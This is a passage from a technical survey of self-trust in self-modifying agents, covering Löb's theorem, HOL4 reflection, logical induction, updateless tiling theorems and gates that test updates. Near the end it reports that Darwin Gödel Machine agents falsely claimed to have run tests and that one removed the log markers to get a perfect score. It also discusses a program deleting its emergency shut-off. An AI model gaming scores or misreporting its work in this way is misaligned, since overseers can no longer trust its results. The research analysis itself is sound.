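A parent and its successor could both use a theory of this kind and agree that it is consistent. But consistency is enough to trust a proof that the water never passes the mark only if, whenever a flood happened, there would be a proof that it did. That proof might again need numbers that the theory can't show to exist. The parent would also have to reason about long-running programs without knowing that every number has a double. T_κ keeps all of PA's arithmetic, but it can prove its own consistency only on the condition that κ > 0.

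### An implementation in HOL4

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), Fallenstein and Kumar built a version of the scheme in the theorem prover HOL4. HOL4 uses higher-order logic (HOL), whose statements can be about all functions and all sets of numbers, as well as all numbers.

Kumar and others had already described HOL's formulas and rules of proof inside HOL4, creating an inner copy of the logic that the outer logic can reason about. They had also proved a soundness theorem, that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL. This isn't enough to draw conclusions in the outer logic, because a model might interpret the inner symbols in an unintended way. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore wrote a program that constructs a model in which the inner symbols have the same meaning as the outer ones. Given a formula, the program works up from the smallest parts, proving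 that each part's inner and outer meanings match. Together, the model and the soundness theorem yield reflection, meaning that if inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true.

The construction needs a set large enough to contain a model of HOL, and HOL can't prove that such a set exists. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume that there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal, an uncountable size that we can't reach from smaller sizes by taking power sets or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. Proofs in inner HOL can't use this assumption. For them to assume one inaccessible cardinal, we have to assume two outside inner HOL, and so on.

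To repeat the step indefinitely, they define LCA(t), which states roughly that there are t inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. Their program then proves the following for every v.

If inner HOL proves "for every t, LCA(t) → Safe(t, v)", then for every t, LCA(t+1) → Safe(t, v).

The variable t plays the role of κ. Each use of reflection requires one more cardinal, and each handover uses up one step of safety, so the two changes cancel as before. A parent that accepts v only with a proof of the quoted statement can prove the same statement about itself. Anyone who wants to conclude that the parent is safe for every t must accept LCA(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that set theory with a still larger infinity, a Mahlo cardinal, provides a model in which LCA(t) holds for every t.

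Fallenstein and Kumar give the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace any part of itself, including the part that decides on replacements. The prover Milawa already lets users replace its proof checker, but only with one that provably accepts no new theorems. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest that their method could allow a checker that proves more than the old one, as long as there is a proof that the new checker is sound.

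They didn't build the operating system. An outside expert who assessed the work in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) knew of no earlier system that supported towers of reflection of any depth in a general-purpose mechanized logic, and guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. But the expert noted that there was no case study and apparently no proof checker that could run inside HOL, which a self-updating program would need.

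MIRI's *New paper* reports that implementing the scheme exposed difficulties that were not obvious from the theory. The main one came from HOL's type variables, which stand for arbitrary types. The program can't handle a statement that mentions the type it uses as its universe of sets, because that type would have to be smaller than itself.

The next step was a toy agent that would use model polymorphism in a simulated world called Botworld. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, described progress as slow because HOL itself needed further development. In an interview for Creighton (2019), *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, Kumar called the proof a massive undertaking. Kumar said that the team had built much of the infrastructure and better understood what a prototype would take, but reported no finished theorem or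 agent.

One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers suggested a simpler solution: adding reflection axioms up to some large finite depth. The reviewer also doubted that future AI systems would reason mainly by proving theorems. Soares replied that nobody at MIRI was reluctant to pick a big number. They wanted to understand why their best models of abstract reasoning couldn't handle self-reference, and a finite tower of axioms would avoid the problem without explaining it. Such a tower is enough for a lock that will change programs a hundred times. T_κ is useful when the designers can't set a limit in advance or don't want to lose strength at each handover.

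## Probabilistic self-trust and logical induction

Under model polymorphism, the lock program still acts only on proof. A designer could instead let the parent hand over the valves when its successor is very probably safe, and treat the successor's conclusions as very probably true. Löb's theorem restricts what a theory can prove about its own proofs, and it isn't obvious that the same restriction applies to probabilities.

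Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász worked out the first theory of this kind at a MIRI workshop in November 2012 and released a draft paper in March 2013. They started from Tarski's theorem that arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes two standard responses, which are to define truth in a larger language or to leave some sentences neither true nor false. The four authors instead gave the language a symbol for its own probabilities.

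### Probabilities of probabilities

Let P assign a probability to every sentence of a language that includes a symbol for P itself. P gives theorems probability 1 and obeys the usual laws of probability. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) states the further condition, which holds for all fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

So if the probability of φ lies strictly between two fractions, P is certain that it does.

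Consider the sentence "you assign me a probability below 30%". The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence W equivalent to P(W) < 0.3.

1. Suppose P(W) is below 0.3. By the condition, "P(W) < 0.3" has probability 1. But that sentence is equivalent to W, so P(W) is 1, a contradiction.
2. Suppose P(W) is above 0.3. Then "P(W) > 0.3" has probability 1. It implies that W is false, so P(W) is 0, another contradiction.
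3. P(W) is therefore exactly 0.3.

P can't be certain that P(W) = 0.3, because that equation implies that W is false, and P would then have to give W probability 0. The condition doesn't require this certainty, since it covers only strict inequalities. P is certain that P(W) lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, and likewise for any narrower range around 0.3. It gives probability 0.3 to P(W) being slightly below 0.3 and probability 0.7 to P(W) being at least 0.3. The theory avoids Tarski's theorem by giving up only exact statements about its probabilities.

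Christiano and his co-authors proved that any consistent theory has an assignment P that satisfies the condition. An early reader noticed that the theorem, as worded, covered only sentences that don't mention P, and that an assignment using only probabilities 0 and 1 would trivially satisfy that version. But the proof covered the whole language, where sentences like W rule out an assignment using only 0 and 1.

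The proof uses a fixed-point theorem from topology, which shows that P exists but not how to find it. No program could compute P, even approximately, because P assigns 1 to every theorem of PA and 0 to every sentence PA refutes, and no program can separate those two sets. The theorem being proved also starts from axioms that don't mention P, so it doesn't provide induction for formulas about probabilities. An agent might want such induction when reasoning about a long line of successors.

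Fallenstein showed that the procrastination paradox also occurs in this logic. According to *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, the proof doesn't define "someone presses the button later" by recursion, so banning recursion that lacks a base case may not prevent the paradox.

Yudkowsky had already cautioned that the Löbian obstacle remained, and that overcoming it would take a computable version of the theory and a worked example of a self-modifying agent that used it. Three years later, logical induction provided a computable theory but no example of such an agent.

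### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes probabilities that change from day to day as a theorem prover runs. By day n the prover has listed finitely many theorems, for instance all those with PA proofs of at most n symbols. A share in a sentence φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n, Pₙ(φ), is between $0 and $1 and serves as the probability of φ.

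A trader is a rule that produces an order each day to buy or sell shares at these prices. The size of the order can depend on all prices up to and including that day's. We value a trader's cash and shares under every assignment of truth values that obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes the theorems listed so far true. A trader *exploits* the market if, across these valuations, its losses stay within a fixed limit but its gains have no limit.

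A market is a **logical inductor** if no efficient trader exploits it. An efficient trader is one that computes its order for day n in time polynomial in n.

For example, suppose the price of 1 + 1 = 2 stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share a day. It would risk a limited amount until the prover listed the theorem and then gain 50 cents a day without limit, so the price can't stay there.

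A trader can also profit from sentences that PA never proves. PA proves Freer's disjunction, ¬□⊥ ∨ □¬□⊥, but neither half of it. If the halves cost 20 and 30 cents, a trader can buy one share of each for 50 cents. Once the prover has listed the disjunction, the pair is worth at least $1 under every remaining truth assignment. An inductor's prices for the two halves must therefore sum to at least $1 in the limit.

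Prices can also become accurate before the prover finds a proof. Suppose a program can quickly write down a sequence of theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … whose proofs are enormous. In the lock, φₙ might be "the controller keeps the water below the red mark in test n", where the test takes far more than n days to simulate. A trader could repeatedly buy a share of φₙ whenever it costs less than 99 cents, wait for the proof and collect the profit. To prevent this, Pₙ(φₙ) must approach $1 as n grows. For large n, the inductor therefore assigns a probability near 1 to success in test n by day n, long before the simulation could finish. This can happen even if PA doesn't prove that every test succeeds.

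### Prices that no efficient trader can beat

Garrabrant and colleagues build a logical inductor by combining all the efficient traders into one and setting prices that the combined trader can't beat.

A program can list the efficient traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and cutting the program off when it exceeds the limit. The algorithm lets the kth trader on the list join on day k. It makes a copy of this trader for each whole number b and scales down the copy's orders so that the copy never loses more than b dollars. It then combines all the copies into one trader by adding up their orders, with weight 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ for the copy of trader k with budget b.

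If some trader exploits the market, one of its copies has a large enough budget to do so too. The combined trader gets a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited profit, while its losses from all the other copies total at most $2. So the combined trader also exploits the market.

The day's prices are based on a rule that raises the price of every sentence the combined trader would buy and lowers the price of every sentence it would sell, keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Traders' orders must depend continuously on prices, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem there are prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At those prices the combined trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, and neither can earn it anything. The algorithm searches through fractions until it finds prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. Its total gain then stays below $1, so it doesn't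 exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

The continuity requirement also makes it possible to price sentences about their own prices. Let Wₙ be the sentence "on day n, the price of Wₙ is below 30 cents". A trader that could buy one share at any price below 30 cents and sell one at any other price would trade at every price. A continuous trader has to stop buying before it starts selling, so there is some price at which it does neither. The price of Wₙ on day n therefore approaches 30 cents as n grows, so closely that no efficient trader can tell whether it will be below 30 cents.

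### The self-trust theorem

Let f(n) be some day after n, such as day 2ⁿ. The function f can grow as fast as we like, as long as a program can compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). Garrabrant and colleagues show that an inductor's price for φₙ on day n approaches the price it expects φₙ to have on day f(n). For example, if it expects the later price to be either 10 or 90 cents with equal probability, today's price should be about 50 cents.

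The self-trust theorem concerns the cases in which the later price is high. Fix a threshold pₙ and a small margin δₙ for each n. Let Iₙ be 0 if the price of φₙ on day f(n) is at most pₙ, and 1 if it is at least pₙ + δₙ. In between, Iₙ rises in a straight line. Write Eₙ for the expected value according to the prices on day n, and count φₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Then

Eₙ(φₙ × Iₙ) ≳ pₙ × Eₙ(Iₙ),

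where ≳ means that any amount by which the left side falls short shrinks to zero as n grows. The theorem applies when an efficient program can write down the sentences φₙ and margins δₙ. The thresholds may depend on the inductor's prices, in the same continuous way as a trader's orders.

Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and φₙ is the claim that a certain valve movement is safe. Today the inductor gives φₙ a 40% chance, and Eₙ(Iₙ) is 0.2, so it assigns roughly a 20% chance to being more than 95% confident in φₙ later. By the theorem, Eₙ(φₙ × Iₙ) is at least about 0.19. This leaves a probability of at most about 0.01 that the inductor becomes that confident and φₙ is false. So if it learned today that it would later be more than 95% confident, it should give φₙ a probability of about 0.95 or more.

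If the left side stayed below the right by some fixed amount on infinitely many days, a trader could exploit the market. It would buy a contract that pays Iₙ dollars if φₙ is true and sell one that pays pₙ × Iₙ dollars in any case, building both approximately from shares in sentences about the later price. On day f(n), it would sell Iₙ shares of φₙ. Iₙ is above 0 only when the price is above pₙ, so this sale would bring in enough to pay what the trader owes on the second contract. If φₙ is true, the first contract would cover the shares it sold. The trader would therefore keep the original difference in price between the two contracts whether φₙ is true or false, and it could repeat the trade. The theorem uses a gradual threshold because Iₙ, the number of shares sold, must change continuously with the price.

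### Where Löb's argument breaks down

Löb's proof used a sentence L equivalent to "if L is provable, then φ". Replacing φ with ⊥ and "provable" with "priced at 95 cents or more on day f(n)" gives the sentence Lₙ, which is "on day f(n), the price of Lₙ will be below 95 cents".

Suppose the inductor trusted its later prices with a sharp threshold. Given a later price of 95 cents or more, it would have to consider Lₙ at least 95% likely, even though Lₙ is false at such a price. It could follow this rule only by excluding such a price, which would make Lₙ practically certain. The price of Lₙ would then rise towards $1 and reach the level the inductor had excluded.

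A logical inductor avoids this because the price of Lₙ on day f(n) settles extremely close to 95 cents. If the margin is one cent, Iₙ is then close to 0, so both sides of the inequality are too, and the theorem guarantees almost nothing about Lₙ. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this weaker form of trust an advantage. Conditional on Lₙ's later price being 95 cents or more, the inductor correctly considers Lₙ false, so it can disagree with its later self about a sentence that the later price would make false.

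The case where φₙ is ⊥ is also harmless. The left side of the theorem is then close to 0, so Eₙ(Iₙ) must be too, which means the inductor doesn't expect to give ⊥ a high price on day f(n). *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) contrasts this with ordinary proof, where a sufficiently strong reasoner that trusts its own proofs of ⊥ is inconsistent. The formula □⊥ → ⊥ rules out proofs of ⊥ of every length, whereas a single finite calculation determines the price on day f(n).

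A parent that relied on proof needed a safety proof at least roughly as long as its successor's proof budget. A logical inductor comes to trust, by day n, the prices it will assign on day f(n), however fast f grows. This is possible because its trust requires only high probability, not proof.

### Confidence in consistency

An inductor for PA also becomes confident that PA has no short contradictions. For any computable function f, the probability it assigns on day n to PA having no proof of a contradiction in f(n) symbols or fewer approaches 1 as n grows. The same holds for any other consistent theory, even a stronger one such as set theory (if set theory is consistent), although the inductor learns only from PA proofs.

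Garrabrant and colleagues admit that this is unimpressive by itself, because a program could assume that every theory is consistent until it finds a contradiction. But a logical inductor also learns to reject inconsistent theories early. If an efficient program lists a sequence of inconsistent theories, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to the nth theory being inconsistent approaches 1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long to find by then.

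This could help a parent trust a successor that reasons in a stronger theory than its own. If the successor proves that the water never passes the red mark, the parent can trust the proof as long as the successor's theory is consistent. So a parent that is confident the theory has no proof of a contradiction up to a certain length can be confident that there will be no flood up to a certain time.

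The inductor never becomes certain that PA is consistent. In the limit, it gives probability 1 only to theorems and 0 only to sentences that the theory refutes, so the probability of ¬□⊥ ends up strictly between 0 and 1, and not necessarily near 1. The inductor becomes almost sure that a valve that closes on finding a PA proof of 0 = 1 won't close within f(n) steps, but it always keeps some probability that the valve will close eventually. As Weaver found for quantified belief, confidence in each instance doesn't become confidence in the general statement.

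The designers can instead condition the inductor on ¬□⊥, since its probability isn't 0. Garrabrant and colleagues show that conditioning an inductor on a new axiom gives an inductor for the enlarged theory, here PA+1. The new inductor assigns ¬□⊥ probability 1 but assigns the consistency of PA+1 a probability strictly between 0 and 1.

### Guarantees without a date

The parent in the lock decides on a particular day whether to hand over, but the theorems describe what happens as the number of days grows. A logical inductor still meets the criterion if we change its prices on any finite number of days, so its price for "this successor is safe" could be badly wrong on the day of the handover. Early prices can also be inconsistent with each other. In one of Garrabrant and colleagues' examples, an inductor on day 17 gives φ ∧ ψ a probability of 0.12 and ψ a probability of 0.01, so the conditional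 probability of φ given ψ is 1,200%.

There is also no general way to calculate how long to wait for a theorem's price to approach $1. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence and each threshold of 90 cents, 99 cents, 99.9 cents and so on, a day after which the price would stay above that threshold if the sentence were a theorem. For any sentence, we could then watch the price while running a search that eventually finds a proof if there is one. If the sentence isn't a theorem, its price settles below $1, so we would eventually see it below one of the thresholds after the computed day. This would tell us whether the sentence is a theorem of PA, and no program can decide that for every sentence.

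The algorithm is also far too slow to use. When it checks a possible set of prices, it considers every way the traded sentences could be true or false, and 100 sentences allow 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can run but has still been useful as a model of ideal reasoning.

### A successor with different beliefs

The self-trust theorem covers the inductor's own later prices. A successor with a different design might have different prices, and the argument for the theorem would then fail. The trader has to sell its shares of φₙ in the original market on day f(n), and a high price in the successor's market doesn't guarantee a buyer in the original one.

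An inductor can still come to trust another reasoner from its record. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them. If a successor quickly produces a sequence of claims that are all theorems, the inductor learns to price them near $1 without proving that the successor reasons correctly. This would help with Weaver's assistant, whose reports the machine had to check line by line. But the guarantee holds only if the claims are theorems and a polynomial-time program can generate them, so it doesn't cover a successor that needs much longer to find each one.

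Levine suggests using logical induction in games between programs. FairBot can only distinguish between finding a proof that its opponent will cooperate and not finding one. A logical inductor could assign a probability to the opponent's cooperation while the proof search is still running.

A program also needs a decision rule to act on such a probability, and a logical inductor doesn't provide one. The algorithm also has no way to spend more time on an urgent question, such as whether to hand over the valves, than on an unrelated one about prime numbers.

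Adding the obvious rule of taking the action with the highest expected payoff can go wrong too. A reader of *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gave an example using the theory of Christiano and his co-authors. Let G be equivalent to P(G) < 0.1, so that G has probability 0.1. Action A pays 10 if G is false and 0 if it is true, while action B always pays 5. A's expected payoff should therefore be 9. Suppose, however, that the agent is practically certain it will choose B. The theory then allows the probability of G given that the agent chooses A to be above 0.5. If it is, A appears to be worth less than 5, so the agent chooses B.

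## Approving a successor by expected utility or by testing

A parent that maximises expected utility can approve a successor without a proof that it is safe, as long as handing over has at least as much expected utility as any other action available to the parent.

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to an agent that reasons with probabilities. Suppose the agent knows that its probabilities for a sentence and its negation add up to 1. It can then prove that it gives ⊥ a probability below 95%. So it can prove "if I give ⊥ a probability of 95% or more, then ⊥", because it has already proved that the condition is false. If Löb's theorem did carry over, the agent would have a proof of ⊥, which a consistent agent can't have.

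Armstrong removed an obstacle but didn't show that such an agent would approve successors like itself. Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport sketched the first results of this kind for updateless agents in *Understanding Trust*, dated March 2025.

### When an agent has no reason to rewrite itself

The agents follow a version of updateless decision theory that uses probabilities instead of proofs. A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. For each observation, the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, conditional on its policy assigning that action to that observation. It calculates expected utility from its original beliefs, without updating on the observation.

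A standard puzzle shows why the decision rule of an agent that updates on what it observes can fail to tile. A predictor that is never wrong tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. An agent that updates on seeing heads will refuse, since paying can now only lose money. If it can rewrite itself before the toss, it will therefore become an agent that pays, which means its original decision rule doesn't tile. An updateless agent already pays on heads, so it has no reason to rewrite itself.

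Demski and colleagues model a self-modification as an action that fixes the agent's response to some later observation. For each self-modification, there is another action that looks the same from outside but leaves the code unchanged, as when a robot only pretends to solder its own circuits. They also assume fairness, which means that the agent's utility depends only on its behaviour and not on how it came to behave that way. They need this assumption because any theorem would fail in a world that punished agents for keeping their code.

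The result follows almost immediately for an agent that chooses its whole policy at once. Any policy that involves rewriting has a counterpart that behaves identically without rewriting, and by fairness the counterpart is just as good. But this agent decides all its later responses in advance, which conflicts with the Vingean principle.

The more interesting theorem covers an agent that chooses one response at a time. Suppose one of the lock program's options this morning is to rewrite itself so that it will open the left valve if the water is high this afternoon.

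1. By fairness, rewriting is worth the same as performing the harmless double this morning and opening the left valve this afternoon.
2. That pair of actions is worth no more than the best pair the program could choose without changing its code.
3. The program expects at least as much if it makes the best choice this morning and knows only that its afternoon action will be *whichever one belongs to the best pair*.
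4. The afternoon action that belongs to the best pair is also the one that looks best on its own.
5. The program already knows that this afternoon it will take the action that looks best on its own, so that condition adds nothing. Rewriting is therefore worth no more than the best morning action that leaves the code alone.

The program never works out which valve it will open, so the argument is closer to what the Vingean principle requires. But lines 3 and 4 are assumptions, and line 4 rules out coordination failures. For example, suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, and doesn't remember the first press when it makes the second. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. If it expects its other choice to be red, it chooses red, and it would gain by rewriting itself to choose green both times.

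Line 3, which the paper calls Faith in Joint Argmax, matters most. Suppose the program values opening the left valve at 10 and the right valve at 6, but hasn't yet compared them and gives a 25% chance to its afternoon calculation favouring the right one. It then expects only 9 from "whichever valve I calculate to be best", so it rewrites itself to open the left valve, which is worth 10. Line 3 rules this out by requiring the program to know how good its choice will be before it knows what the choice is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it, and they concede that the requirement almost violates the Vingean principle.

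The theorem also assumes that each self-modification affects only a single later response and can't trigger further modifications. And it shows only that the agent doesn't *strictly* prefer to rewrite itself. If the lock program assigned zero probability to its emergency shut-off routine ever being triggered, deleting the routine would have the same expected utility as keeping it, and the theorem would permit either.

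### Allowing for an error

In the valve example, line 3 fails by 1. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* allows line 3 to fail by up to ε and shows that the agent then prefers no self-modification by more than ε. The proof uses line 3 only once, and the other steps do not increase the error.

The note is unsigned and undated, but it cites a manuscript from September 2025. The website's front page, *Welcome to my digital garden!*, names its owner as Ed and lists a paper on cyclic ablation among Ed's projects. That paper is probably Eduard Kapelko's *Cyclic Ablation* (2025), so Kapelko probably wrote the note.

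To make ε shrink, the note considers an agent that faces the same decisions many times and learns from its rewards how good each pair of actions is. Under further assumptions, the agent's preference for self-modification, averaged over time, goes to zero. One version of this result assumes that what the agent does at one observation is statistically independent of what it does at the other. Another instead has the agent try every pair of actions infinitely often, though more and more rarely. Under that version, a lock program whose actions include opening both pairs of gates would have to keep repeating that action for ever, at longer and longer intervals.

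The program's average preference for a bad rewrite would still go to zero if it strongly preferred one only on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, but even one of those days might be enough for it to remove its safeguards. The note also leaves open what happens when a successor learns its own probabilities separately.

Demski and colleagues would like to build on logical induction instead. But an updateless agent acts on its original beliefs, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. They want the agent to act as if it had updated whenever ignoring the evidence gains it nothing. For example, suppose the predictor's coin has an unknown bias and the agent first sees some practice tosses. If the predictor pays on tails according to what the agent would have done after *those same tosses*, the agent should use them to estimate the bias, and pay if the chance of heads is below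 10/11. They conjecture that extra conditions on a logical inductor would produce this behaviour and a better tiling theorem. In *Coherent Care*, from February 2026, Demski was still trying to narrow a long list of ideas to an achievable next step.

### Gates that must give an answer

Developers often test an update to decide whether to accept it. Moser and colleagues study gates, such as test suites and automated reviewers, that must always halt with a verdict. They prove that no such gate accepts every improvement and nothing else. The proof needs only a simple score, which is 1 if a program halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise.

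Let the current agent p be a program that outputs 0. For any gate that always halts, we can write a program q that contains its own code, using the same trick as CliqueBot, and runs the gate on the update from p to q. It then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if the gate rejects, so either verdict on q is wrong.

Several ways of relaxing the requirement fail as well:

- **Choosing from a list.** We could ask the gate only to find one improvement in a list of proposals, if there is one. But the list might consist of copies of p and a single program that does badly if the gate picks it and well otherwise.
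- **Tossing coins.** Suppose a gate used randomness and gave the wrong verdict at most a third of the time. An ordinary program could work through all the possible tosses and take the likelier verdict, which would always be right.
- **Hiding the code.** This makes q harder to write, but q still exists.

The theorem doesn't apply to a gate that consults a person, because such a gate isn't a program that always halts.

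Löb's theorem also relies on self-reference, but it creates a different difficulty. The lock program is allowed to reject some good successors. Its problem is that it can't prove its own rule is safe to follow, though a parent with a stronger theory can. In contrast, no theory would let a gate accept every improvement and reject everything else.

Both subjects apply to a gate that accepts an update only if it finds a proof, at most k symbols long, that the update scores 1. With this gate, q scores 0 if there is a proof of that length that q scores 1, and it scores 1 otherwise, so q is AntiBot with different outputs. If the proof system is sound, no such proof exists, so the gate rejects q even though q scores 1 and is an improvement. Any proof that q scores 1 must be longer than k symbols.

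A proof-based gate is incomplete even without a limit on proof length. To recognise an improvement, it must prove that the old agent scores 0, which may be because the old agent runs forever. A program can list everything that a proof system proves, but no program can list all the true improvements. Moser and colleagues conclude that every sound gate of this kind misses infinitely many of them.

### Rising scores and falling performance

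A gate can be reliable when the score has a time limit. Suppose a program gets credit only if it outputs 1 within T steps, and the gate considers a fixed number of proposals and spends a limited time generating each. The gate can run every proposal and choose the first that beats the current agent. The program q is no longer a problem, because it would have to run the whole gate inside itself, which takes more than T steps, so it scores 0.

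However, the gate is reliable only about the limited score. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates that we can illustrate with the lock program. A test gives the program ten boats and allows an hour for each. The first version gets every boat to the top but always takes more than an hour per boat.

| Version | Boats up within the hour (measured score) | Boats up later | Boats never up | True score |
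|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts every update because each one raises the measured score. After five updates, half the boats never reach the top. None of these programs refers to the gate or contains code to fool it. Repeating the test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend doing this periodically. It is still unknown how fast the loss can grow if the proposals adapt to the schedule of longer tests.

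### The Gödel machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, is the best-known design that requires proof. It can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after its search finds a proof that the rewrite raises expected utility. If its axioms are true, it never makes a rewrite that lowers expected utility, but it misses improvements that it can't prove. It may miss some of them because of the Löbian obstacle. A rewrite that installs a new proof searcher is worthwhile only if the later rewrites it approves are worthwhile, and the machine can't prove in general that what its axioms prove is true.

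The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the proof with a test. A coding agent edits its own code to produce a new version, which attempts a set of programming tasks. Versions that still work go into an archive, and those with higher scores are more likely to become the parents of further versions. The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The underlying language model and the procedure for testing versions and choosing parents stayed the same throughout.

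The team also tried to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had run tests. It scored agents using markers in the logs, and one version got a perfect score by removing the markers without solving the problem.

Later in 2025, Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and colleagues found that a coding agent's own score poorly predicts how well its descendants will do. Their Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore judges how promising an agent is by its descendants' scores. The parent in the lock would also want to know about its successor's descendants, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine gets this information only after building and running them.

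### Does the obstacle matter for real systems?

There are good reasons to doubt that it does. People predict their own behaviour well enough to make plans, without proving that their reasoning is sound. Engineers routinely prove facts about particular programs, although no algorithm can do this for every program. But neither example involves approving something much more capable than the approver. A person is usually about as capable tomorrow as today, and the engineers can study the program they are verifying.

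MIRI didn't expect real agents to act only on proofs. In comments published by Open Philanthropy, a MIRI researcher argued that any general AI will face questions whose answers it can't fully deduce, and that a theory of reasoning under this limitation would make such systems easier to understand and design.

Demski has moved further from the original approach and lost interest in Löbian tiling, according to a reply under *seeking collaborators* that is evidently Demski's. The reasons given are that results based on probability seem strong enough and need solutions that look less suspicious. Demski also considers it better to prove safety properties of the system as a whole than to prove a safety condition for every action. Demski still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation, but would prefer to use Payor's lemma instead of Löb's theorem.

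The reply answered a commenter who wanted to avoid the obstacle by assuming a "fixed meta level", a top level of the learning algorithm that never changes. The Darwin Gödel Machine's testing procedure is an example, and the commenter considered current deep learning another. The system below the top level could still become very powerful. Its designers would have to trust the fixed procedure, but the system would never have to approve a replacement for it. The commenter thought this might make it easier to prove, or at least argue, that the system would end up with desirable properties.

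The objection is that the fixed level may not control everything that matters. A further reply argued that if we don't know what algorithm a trained system has learned, we can't rule out that it contains an inner agent with its own views on self-improvement. Arguments about where training eventually converges don't settle this, because interesting systems take too long to converge. The commenter answered that good guarantees about the whole system would imply that its parts are too limited to improve themselves, but doubted that people could work out suitable training methods within two decades.

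Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's objection to separate rules for code changes applies here too, since a program that can't alter its own top level might build another machine without one. A fixed top level also has to make good decisions. In the ten-boat example, every update passes through a gate that never changes.
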